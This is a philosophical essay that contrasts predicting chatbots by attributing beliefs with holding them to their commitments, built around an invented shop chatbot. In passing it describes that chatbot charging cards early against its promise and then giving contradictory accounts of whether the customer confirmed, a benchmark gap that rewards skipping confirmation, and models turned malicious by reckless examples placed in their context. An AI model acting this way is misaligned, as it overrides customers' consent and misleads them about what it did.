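# Holding language models to commitments versus attributing beliefs to predict them

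## Predicting a chatbot and holding it to its word

People attribute thoughts to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, either to predict what the program will do or to keep track of what it has told people and hold it to that. Philosophers described both practices among humans long before chatbots existed. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are usually cited for the first, and Robert Brandom for the second. What we predict a person will do usually matches what we hold them to, because most people do roughly what they said they would. The two practices are easier to tell apart with language models.

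In an invented example, a shop's chatbot tells a customer, "I will not charge your card until you confirm." An engineer reruns the conversation 100 times from that point, with a second program playing the customer, and the chatbot charges the card early in 7 runs. Two people could agree on everything in the transcripts and still draw different conclusions. Someone predicting the chatbot says there is a 7% chance of an early charge next time. Someone holding it to its word says it was bound in all 100 runs not to charge early, and did wrong in 7.

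The reruns start just after the promise, which matters because the chatbot might have made no promise in some runs if the engineer had started from the customer's first message. Charging the customer early in those runs would not have broken a promise.

### Why the same conversation can go differently

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, building the reply one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

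In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Shanahan (2022) describes a language model's task as predicting how a fragment of text might go on. The most probable continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "Neil Armstrong". To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers place hidden text before whatever the user types. Shanahan's example introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives two sample questions with their answers, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of the next question. Companies now also train their models to play the assistant, and the hidden text, known as the system prompt, mostly contains instructions. The shop's system prompt would contain the returns policy and the rule about charging cards.

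The system prompt and all the messages so far make up the context. The promise about the card affects later replies because it is part of that context. Another customer talking to the same model at the same moment has a context without that promise. We therefore use *instance* to mean a model together with the text of one conversation. "The chatbot" means the whole system, including the software that passes text to and from the model.

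Reruns differ mostly because of sampling. If the model gives a probability of 0.07 to the token that starts an early charge, it will come up about 7 times in 100. Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token, but in practice replies still vary. For the 2025 study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

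The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and so on how many other people are using it. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Once one token differs, everything after it may differ too, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small early rounding differences can lead models that reason at length before answering into different chains of thought, with some effect on how often they answer correctly.

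### When the chatbot can act

Many chatbots can now use tools, which are programs the model calls by writing specially formatted text, such as a function name with an order number and a payment method. The surrounding software recognises the format and runs the function. The model is still only producing tokens, but its choice between two tokens can now determine whether it asks the customer or charges the card.

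*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test in the research literature to the invented shop. Its system prompt is a store's policy document, and at each turn the model either writes to a simulated customer or calls a tool. The policy requires the model to list the details of any cancellation, return or exchange and get an explicit "yes" before going ahead. The store's software enforces some of the rules, for instance by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but other rules appear only in the prompt. The scoring compares the final state of the store's database with the correct one and checks that the customer got the right information. Yao and colleagues point out that a model may therefore process a return without asking for confirmation and still get full marks.

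Real products carry similar instructions. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, reproduced the hidden instructions for a web-browsing agent made by OpenAI. They required the model to ask for final confirmation before any last step with outside effects, such as a purchase. In its system card for a later version, OpenAI said it *aims* to have the model ask for such confirmations. *Aims* is accurate because an instruction makes the behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For a stronger safeguard, the invented shop could have its payment software refuse every charge until the customer pressed a button. This would reduce the chance of an early charge to about zero without changing what the chatbot had promised.

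Such agents commonly get different results when they repeat the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in a set, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could do a task often didn't succeed on every run, and the larger models were frequently no more consistent than the smaller ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of those on all five. Even a small failure rate makes a long run of successes unlikely. If a chatbot keeps its promise in 93% of conversations, and the conversations are independent, it has about a 48% chance of keeping it in ten out of ten.

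### Beliefs and desires, commitments and entitlements

The engineer can get the 7% figure by counting, without attributing any thoughts to the chatbot. But the count covers one conversation with one kind of customer, and even there, 7 early charges in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. It gives little help in predicting what the chatbot will do with a customer who writes in Spanish or wants to pay by gift card. For that, people do what they do with each other, and ask what the chatbot believes and wants. A belief, in the ordinary sense, is how someone takes things to be, and a desire is what they would like to come about. Someone who wants coffee and believes the café is open will probably set off for the café, whichever street they start from. Dennett calls this way of predicting a thing, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the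 *intentional stance*.

Shanahan finds the habit of attributing beliefs to machines harmless in most cases, though he denies that a simple question-answering chatbot has beliefs, properly speaking. Someone who attributes beliefs to a chatbot only to predict it can put that dispute off as long as the attributions work. People also say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but no one takes the remark seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. The watch is a useful case because people attribute beliefs to it without holding it to commitments, whereas customers do ask a shop's chatbot to get it right next time.

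People who hold a chatbot to its word rely on the notions of commitment and entitlement. A *commitment* is what a speaker is bound to by what they have said or done, whether or not they live up to it. An *entitlement* is a speaker's right to make a commitment. Others can challenge that right, and reasons or a good record can support it. For example, a shop assistant who promises delivery by Friday is committed to Friday. If the customer asks how the assistant can be so sure, the assistant could point to the courier's timetable or to a year of parcels that arrived on time. An assistant with no answer had no right to make the promise, but is still committed to it. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) holds that every claim works this way. Anyone who claims something makes a commitment, and others can always question their entitlement to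 it.

To *attribute* a commitment is to take someone else to be bound by it, and to *acknowledge* one is to take oneself to be bound. *Scorekeeping* means tracking each speaker's commitments and entitlements and updating them with every move in the conversation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the output of language models prompts people to keep score, but that the models keep none. The customer can still attribute a commitment to the chatbot. Whether the chatbot or the shop that deployed it must answer for a breach is a separate question.

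### What gets corrected

The two practices are easiest to tell apart when something goes wrong, because the predictor revises her attribution while the scorekeeper faults the behaviour. Suppose the predictor began by attributing to the chatbot a desire to follow the shop's rules and a belief that charging before a confirmation breaks them. She therefore expected no early charges, but there were seven. She rereads the transcripts and finds that in all seven the customer had written something like "great, that's the one I want", so the chatbot may have believed that this was the confirmation. The new attribution fits the runs she has, and it leads her to expect more early charges with enthusiastic customers. The scorekeeper reads the same transcripts and leaves the commitment unchanged, because liking a product is not confirming a payment. He wants the early charges put right.

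The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. But suppose both say "butter" and the man comes home with margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should change it. The shopper has made a mistake in what he bought, and it would be silly of him to change his list to "margarine". Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the shopper wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him. This is relevant to a chatbot because it has both the rules the shop wrote into its system prompt and the promises it makes as it goes along.

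From its wording alone, the chatbot's sentence "I will not charge your card" could be a forecast or a promise. Anscombe distinguishes estimates of the future from expressions of intention by how a speaker would justify them. A speaker would support an estimate with evidence and an intention with reasons for acting. If the chatbot was estimating its own behaviour, the 7 early charges would show only that it was somewhat overconfident. A customer who reads the sentence as a promise has the stronger complaint that the chatbot broke it.

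A prediction and an intention can also conflict about the same act, as in the case that ends Anscombe's book. St Peter was told that he would deny knowing Jesus, vowed that he would not, and then did. Anscombe concludes that Peter intentionally did what he intended not to do, and *Anscombe on How St. Peter Intentionally Did What He Intended Not to* (Hubbs, 2018) sets out to explain that conclusion. A bystander who trusted the prophecy could have predicted the denial with complete confidence and still held Peter to his vow.

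The test needs some care, because scorekeepers also change their entries, for instance on finding that the chatbot had only said it would *try* not to charge early, or that the customer had told it not to bother asking. A predictor, for its part, may throw out a run because a server crashed halfway through. The two differ in which evidence leads them to revise. The scorekeeper strikes out a commitment because of what the parties said and agreed, not merely because the card was charged. He does still record the breaches, and a record of seven weakens the chatbot's entitlement to make the same promise to the next customer.

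Measurements of these systems can serve either prediction or scorekeeping. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. If a run without an early charge counts as a success, the shop's chatbot has p = 0.93 and scores about 0.74. A chatbot that charged early in 93 runs out of 100 would have p = 0.07 and get the same score. This measure suits the predictor, because the two chatbots are equally easy to predict. The scorekeeper would look at Rabanser and colleagues' separate measure of compliance, the share of tasks in which an agent broke none of the rules set for it. On that measure, the shop's chatbot would score 0.93 and the other 0.07.

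Can we have good grounds for saying what a chatbot is committed to without having good grounds for saying what it believes, or the reverse? The example so far suggests we can, since the customer knows what the chatbot committed itself to but can't be sure what it will do. The reverse also seems possible. If a chatbot has never charged anyone early and has never said when it charges, its behaviour is easy to predict but its commitments are hard to make out. The chatbot that charges early 93 times in 100 is a harder case. At some point people might stop hearing its sentence as a promise, and then the scorekeeper would have needed some of the predictor's regularities all along. The predictor may likewise depend on norms, if she can't say what a chatbot believes without first assuming that it mostly does what its beliefs require of it.

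## Attributing beliefs in order to predict

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the intentional stance with the example of a person playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. Taking the *physical stance*, she would use the laws of physics to trace the electrical signals from the current state of the machine's circuits to the printed move. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. Taking the *design stance*, she would ignore the circuits and follow the program, assuming every part works as designed. Most of us predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether they run on springs or batteries. But Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program.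 Her remaining option is the *intentional stance*, which means treating the computer as a rational opponent and predicting its move by working out which one would be best.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the method into steps. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. Then she predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Suppose the chess player has left a knight where the computer could take it, but the computer would lose a rook three moves later if it did. The computer keeps track of every piece and searches several moves ahead, so it ought to believe that taking the knight loses a rook. Its purpose is to win, so it ought to want to keep the rook, which is worth more than a knight. She therefore predicts that it won't take the knight.

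Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute belief in every truth that matters to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how the system came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may falsely believe that a shop is open because he correctly believes that a friend said so and that the friend is usually right. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones such as survival and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to them. Dennett derives both rules from a more basic one, which is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have.

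Language lets us attribute far more specific beliefs and desires. No one would say that a silent diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but ordering them is excellent evidence that he does. Dennett warns that people often have to say something more exact than they had in mind, and that someone who stands by his word then has an interest in getting exactly what he asked for. The beliefs and desires that people put into words may therefore be a poor model for the rest, and with a chatbot, words are most of the evidence.

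These predictions can easily fail. The chess computer may not search far enough to see the loss of the rook, or its program may have a bug. When a prediction fails, Dennett observes, we first look for something the system didn't know, or wanted more than we thought, and only later question its rationality. The person predicting the shop's chatbot did the same when she found seven early charges and concluded that it had mistaken enthusiasm for confirmation. If her predictions kept failing, she would eventually have to stop assuming the chatbot was rational and go back to the design stance.

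Even a successful prediction leaves out detail. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, and the intentional stance narrows them to the perhaps half a dozen worth considering. We can't use it to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though we may be able to predict which side he will take. Likewise, no one could have used it to predict which of 80 texts about Richard Feynman a model would produce in the Thinking Machines experiment, but one could safely have predicted that the texts would put his birthplace in New York.

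### Whether a predictable system really believes anything

In 1971 Dennett was cautious about what such success shows. He defined an intentional system without claiming that the chess computer really has beliefs. We could call what we attribute to it "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he went further, arguing that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

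This test may seem to count too many things as believers. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett answers that we already knew this and made up the beliefs to fit, so they gave us no predictive power. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, and he accepts that it differs from us only in degree, though the difference is very large. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could equally well regulate the water level in a tank, so little ties its states to temperature. If we add an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the same machinery could do fewer other jobs. So although the test is based only on behaviour, it places heavy demands on a system's internal organisation.

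The charge that beliefs are only a useful fiction is harder to answer, and Dennett has sometimes invited it. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that beliefs don't, strictly speaking, exist, though in practice we can't do without talking about them. Robert Nozick had raised a related worry by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They would understand us as fully as engineers understand thermostats, and attributing beliefs to us might look like a crutch for less intelligent observers.

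Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who didn't see that would have missed a real pattern. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

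Dennett (1991) made this reply more exact in *Real Patterns*, using pictures of black and white dots. The dots form alternating bars, but some randomly chosen dots in each picture have the wrong colour. Someone could describe a picture by listing the colour of every dot, or by saying "alternating bars" and listing the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

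The same test works on the shop's transcripts. Writing down whether the chatbot charged early in each of 100 reruns takes 100 yes-or-no entries, or 100 bits. If early charges come at random in 7% of runs, information theory gives the average cost of recording a run with the best possible code:

−0.07 log₂ 0.07 − 0.93 log₂ 0.93 ≈ 0.37 bits

That makes about 37 bits for all 100 outcomes. (If the chatbot charged early in half the runs, no code would save any bits.) Now suppose it charged early whenever a customer wrote something enthusiastic, and at no other time. Anyone who had the customers' messages and attributed to the chatbot the belief that enthusiasm counts as confirmation could reconstruct all 100 outcomes without a list of exceptions. By Dennett's standard, the attribution would pick out something real in the chatbot's behaviour.

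Two observers may still settle on different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which observer is right. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism about beliefs this leaves. He proposes a stricter test that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation.

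### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson also held that beliefs are what a good interpreter would attribute, but he was interested in understanding speakers rather than predicting them. *Radical Interpretation* (1973) asks what someone could know that would enable them to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. The interpreter hears a man called Kurt say "Es regnet" while it is raining nearby. She cannot conclude from this alone that the words mean that it is raining, because which sentences Kurt accepts depends on both what they mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. If he said "Es regnet" under a clear sky, he might be mistaken about the weather, or the words might mean something else.

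Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right by her own standards, and looks for meanings that make him so. If he and his neighbours usually accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near them and reject it when it isn't, she takes an utterance of the sentence to be true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time. She can then treat an occasional utterance under a clear sky as a mistake. She needs charity because without it she could explain any utterance as the expression of some strange belief, and nothing Kurt said would be evidence for one interpretation over another.

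The interpreter ends up understanding Kurt's words and his reasons for acting. This needn't tell her what he will do next, and Davidson denied that there are strict laws for predicting thoughts and actions. The difference between understanding and predicting matters for the shop's chatbot. Perhaps it wrongly believed that seven customers had confirmed. Or perhaps it uses "confirm" for any expression of enthusiasm, in which case it was right about the customers but used the word oddly. Both readings lead to the same prediction of early charges, so only an interpreter, who wants to know what the chatbot's sentence meant, has to choose between them. The customer took "confirm" in its ordinary English sense.

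### Interpretationism about language models

Philosophers group Dennett and Davidson as interpretationists. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if we can explain or predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. This definition does not exclude language models.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first make the best case they can for the opposing view, that models pass on human writing much as libraries and photocopiers do. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, though the photocopier has no thoughts about him. They argue that even a sentence no one has written before can borrow its meaning from human text, as long as the process that produced it reliably turns intelligible input into intelligible output.

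New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and then state facts about them under the invented name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet in support of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also proposed a task in which a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. They expected models to be able to do this but didn't test it. Coding agents now do something similar all the time when they write and name a new function, then call it by that name in other files.

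The paper also considers whether the reference comes from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers in training, its makers, the user or the reader. If the user's intentions fixed the reference, a name produced from a prompt that a program assembled at random would refer to nobody, which seems wrong. The paper finds the reader more promising, but a theory based on readers must explain why the same letters mean nothing when the wind blows them into sand. Supposing that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simpler, and it also lets us predict how the model would answer further questions about Marion.

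For an interpretationist, that is evidence that the model has the intention. The conclusion is only that people with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what models produce has no literal meaning, because literal meaning needs certain intentions and models can't plausibly have them. An interpretationist would dispute the claim about models' intentions, because on their view a model has whatever intentions best explain what it does.

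Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find strong evidence that models represent the world internally. For example, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could then use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But beliefs and desires also have to guide action in a stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for this inconclusive. They cite coding agents that split a large task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails as evidence in favour. But they also note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts without memories, and that training leaves models with a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt.

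These difficulties don't matter equally to someone who only wants predictions. Getting goals from someone else need not prevent prediction, since employees get many of theirs that way and we predict them well enough at work. The lack of memory mostly affects predictions across sessions, and many products now add stored notes to the context. The patchwork is more serious because if a model tends both to please the customer and to follow the shop's policy, a predictor needs to know which tendency will prevail when they conflict.

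According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* attributes to each instance of a model a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with whatever goals its prompt specifies. This short list covers many conversations. For the shop's chatbot, it correctly predicts that in most runs the chatbot will ask before charging. It is less useful for the seven early charges, where being helpful to an eager customer may have conflicted with following the shop's instructions.

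Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT has the full range of beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from its machinery or a theory of belief, interpretationist or otherwise. They reason that answering a question requires knowledge, that knowing something involves believing it, and that acting involves intention. The argument depends largely on the sense in which ChatGPT answers questions, since a shop's FAQ page also answers them and no one credits the page with knowledge. Cappelen and Dever argue that their description is not metaphor or loose talk, but a sceptic will dispute this.

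A term from Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* lets us make predictions without entering the dispute. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing something, whether or not it really does. Chalmers calls this position quasi-interpretivism. Dennett similarly said of the chess computer in 1971 that the calculation comes out the same whatever we call the things we attribute to it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. That may be true for philosophy as a whole, but the engineer at the shop can make predictions without waiting for them, as long as the quasi-beliefs stay the same long enough to be useful.

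### When the context changes what a model appears to believe

Doubts about stability go back to the first chatbots of this kind. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues described a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that the chatbot had never settled on an object.

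Later work has shown that models do settle some things in advance. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, and helped steer the line towards that word. Shanahan's early caution is therefore no longer a good guide to models in general, though it may still be right about particular cases.

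Context can also change a model's apparent beliefs on a much larger scale. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026), repeated questions about a model's own experience gradually moved it from its usual assistant role to claiming that it was conscious. Other researchers got models to behave maliciously across a wide range of topics by filling the conversation with examples of reckless financial advice. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the name "robustness strategy" for the argument that such fragile behaviour gives us no good reason to attribute a mind.

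However, interpretationism would lead us to expect some of this changeability. If the system prompt says that customers have 30 days to return a product, the chatbot ought to believe that they have 30 days, and if the shop changes the number to 14, the chatbot ought to change its belief. A predictor can easily allow for that, but she has a problem when the context changes the belief without supplying a reason to change it. For example, questions about a model's experience aren't evidence that it is conscious, and one customer's bad investments aren't evidence of how a chatbot should treat the next customer.

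Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models, and they suggest two replies. The first is that each session produces a different agent, so a session that writes poetry and a session that plays chess needn't share any goals. This fits how predictors already work, since the engineer reran one conversation and not the model in general, but it doesn't help when the model changes halfway through a conversation. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that models often say things they don't believe. That could be right, but the predictor would have to say beforehand what will please a given user. If she works it out afterwards from what the model did, attributing the goal doesn't help her predict anything, as with the lectern.

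Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that research on a model's internal mechanisms and research that attributes beliefs and desires to it both need to draw on its behaviour. On this view, looking inside a model isn't enough to find out what it believes. Dennett had already given a reason to agree, which is that an internal state can count as a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour.

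As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to produce later ones. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious. They altered the results stored for the model's own earlier replies without changing the words of the conversation. Then they asked, "who are you?" The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in ten out of ten replies, while the altered one called itself a "language model" in ten out of ten. Beckmann and Butlin needed these answers to learn that the stored numbers affected how the model describes itself, because no one could have learned it from the numbers alone.

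### Which entity has the beliefs

Even if we agree that something believes the customer has confirmed, it isn't obvious what holds that belief. The most familiar candidate is the model itself, meaning the *weights*, the numbers set in training and used in every conversation. But the same weights may be serving one customer who has confirmed and, at the same moment, another who hasn't. Chalmers also objects that a model in this sense is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the beliefs we attribute do.

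A *hardware instance*, a particular machine running the model, is at least concrete, but one machine may handle many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas. Much of the literature therefore favours the *instance*, which Chalmers calls a virtual instance and which is tied to one conversation rather than to a machine. Customers who have confirmed are then talking to different instances from customers who haven't, so the contradiction disappears.

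Instances have their own difficulty, because a company's software may switch models during a conversation, for instance to pass a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin conclude instead that a conversation with two models contains two minds, one after the other. When the same model moves to another server, it can rebuild its stored results almost exactly from the transcript, but a different model can't use those results and has to form its own from the transcript. If the switch came after Claude had written "His hunger" in the rhyming task, the new model would have those two words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and it might end on "habit" instead.

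The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even one model lacks the continuity needed for a lasting individual, because little more than the transcript connects one step of its processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that results stored from earlier steps connect them in far more detail than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 tokens before it).

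Beckmann and Butlin also add the *persona* as a candidate that could deal with changes halfway through a conversation. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character, such as the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across them. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, and the most important dimension ran from assistant-like roles such as librarian to others such as ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a new mind may begin when a conversation moves from one persona to another. Alternatively, a single mind may be present in every conversation where a given model has the same persona active.

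Both versions have problems. If a new mind begins halfway through a conversation, it starts with access to its predecessor's thoughts. If one mind spans many conversations, it can believe in one of them what it denies in another, which is the same contradiction that ruled out the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the conversations are like separate branches, and that different beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The second version also needs personas to have natural boundaries, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for this as preliminary.

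Someone who attributes beliefs only to predict behavior can attribute them to whichever entity gives the best forecast. To predict the next reply in a conversation, that will usually be the instance, along with its persona if the conversation has drifted. To predict replies to next month's customers, the shop would do better to consider the model together with its system prompt and allow for the range of things customers write. If the software switched models after the chatbot had promised not to charge the card, the customer would still see a single conversation containing that promise, but the predictor would need a new forecast because the new model might interpret "great, that's the one I want" differently.

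## Keeping score of commitments

A customer who wants to hold the shop's chatbot to its promise has to keep track of that promise as the conversation continues. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) compares this kind of tracking to keeping score in baseball. Lewis counts seven numbers in a full baseball score: each team's runs, the inning, which half of it is being played, and the current strikes, balls and outs. Some rules specify how play changes the score, and others specify what counts as correct play at a given score. For example, a batter may stay after two strikes but must leave after three.

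Conversations have a score too, which includes whatever the participants take for granted. "Even George could win" is acceptable only if they assume that George is not a leading candidate. But if someone says it to people with no opinion of George, they usually start to assume this, as long as nobody objects. Lewis calls this *accommodation*. Baseball doesn't work this way, since a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. Accommodation can work in a chatbot's favour. Charging the card early doesn't make it true that the customer had confirmed, but if the chatbot then writes "Thanks for confirming" and she doesn't object, both sides may carry on as though she had.

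Lewis considered two accounts of what makes a score correct. The score could be whatever the rules yield when applied to everything that has happened so far, or it could be whatever an authoritative scoreboard shows. For conversation he preferred a mixture, in which the score is what the participants' mental scoreboards register, and a mental scoreboard is whatever in their heads changes roughly as the rules specify. The choice matters with chatbots because a long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and the software may then drop the oldest messages. The promise about the card would no longer influence the chatbot's replies, but it would still be part of the score under the rules and for any customer who remembered it.

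Lewis described a single score for the whole conversation. In Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), each participant keeps a separate score of every other participant's commitments and entitlements. The two ideas are compatible, and *Scorekeeping* (2018) combines them by treating an assertion as both a proposal to add to what everyone takes for granted and a commitment by the speaker.

### How the score changes

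In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom describes a speech act by how it changes the score, meaning the commitments and entitlements people attribute to others or accept as their own. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, sets out the simplest version, in which a speaker's score is a list of the claims the speaker is committed to, with a star beside each one the speaker is also entitled to. Suppose Jill is keeping score on Tom, who is talking about boysenberries.

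1. Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill adds the claim to his list and stars it, because speakers are entitled to their claims by default.
2. She adds whatever she thinks the claim commits him to, such as that boysenberries are coloured. If she thinks that being red is also some evidence that they are edible, she counts him as entitled to say so, though he isn't committed to it.
3. If Tom's list already includes the claim that boysenberries are blue, Jill removes the stars from both colours. He is still committed to both.
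4. If someone makes an appropriate challenge to a claim, Tom loses his star for it. He can get it back by giving a reason or by referring the challenger to someone else who has one.
5. If Tom withdraws a claim, Jill deletes it along with anything that was on the list only because it followed. She may also restore stars that the claim had been blocking.

A speaker who is committed to a claim without being entitled to it is open to sanction, which can be as mild as people no longer taking their word for things. This holds whether the speaker stated the claim or is committed to it because it follows from another of their claims.

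In the second step, Jill uses her own view of what follows, even if Tom disagrees. MacFarlane points out that this can help a speaker as well as trap him. Tom can defend "That apple is ripe" by saying that it is a red Winesap, even if he doesn't think this supports his claim. Scores therefore differ whenever scorekeepers have different background beliefs. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, repeats Brandom's example of a berry that someone has called red. A scorekeeper who thinks it is a raspberry will take the speaker to be committed to its being ripe, while one who thinks it is a blackberry will take the speaker to be committed to its being unripe, since ripe blackberries aren't red.

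Linglib's *Scorekeeping Model of Assertion*, part of a code library that formalises theories from linguistics, represents this as a function that takes two people and returns the first one's score for the second, so two people can have different scores for a third. In Brandom's account, a speaker who can't answer a challenge loses only the entitlement to a commitment. In Linglib's version the speaker loses the commitment itself, so the shop's chatbot could get out of a promise to a customer by failing to justify it.

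### Two scores for one conversation

In one of the seven reruns where the chatbot charged the card early, it makes its promise and the customer then writes, "Great, that's the one I want." She means that she likes the product, but the shop's manager, reading the transcript, takes her words as confirmation. The table shows the score that the customer and the manager each keep for the chatbot over five moves, with claims written in the chatbot's voice.

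| Move | Customer's score for the chatbot | Shop's score for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chatbot promises not to charge the card until she confirms. | Bound by the promise, and entitled to make it. | The same. |
| 2. After her message, it thanks her for confirming and reports that it has charged the card. | Adds "you confirmed" and "I charged your card", both entitled by default. Promise broken. | Adds the same two claims, both entitled. Promise kept. |
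| 3. She asks when she confirmed, and it gives no reason. | "You confirmed" loses its entitlement. | No change, because her message already supports "you confirmed". |
| 4. It states that the order is still waiting for her to confirm. | Adds "you have not confirmed". Entitled to neither this nor "you confirmed". Also adds "I charged your card before you confirmed". | The same additions, and the same loss of entitlement. |
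| 5. It withdraws "you confirmed". | Deletes that claim and restores entitlement to "you have not confirmed". Promise still broken. | The same changes. Promise still kept. |

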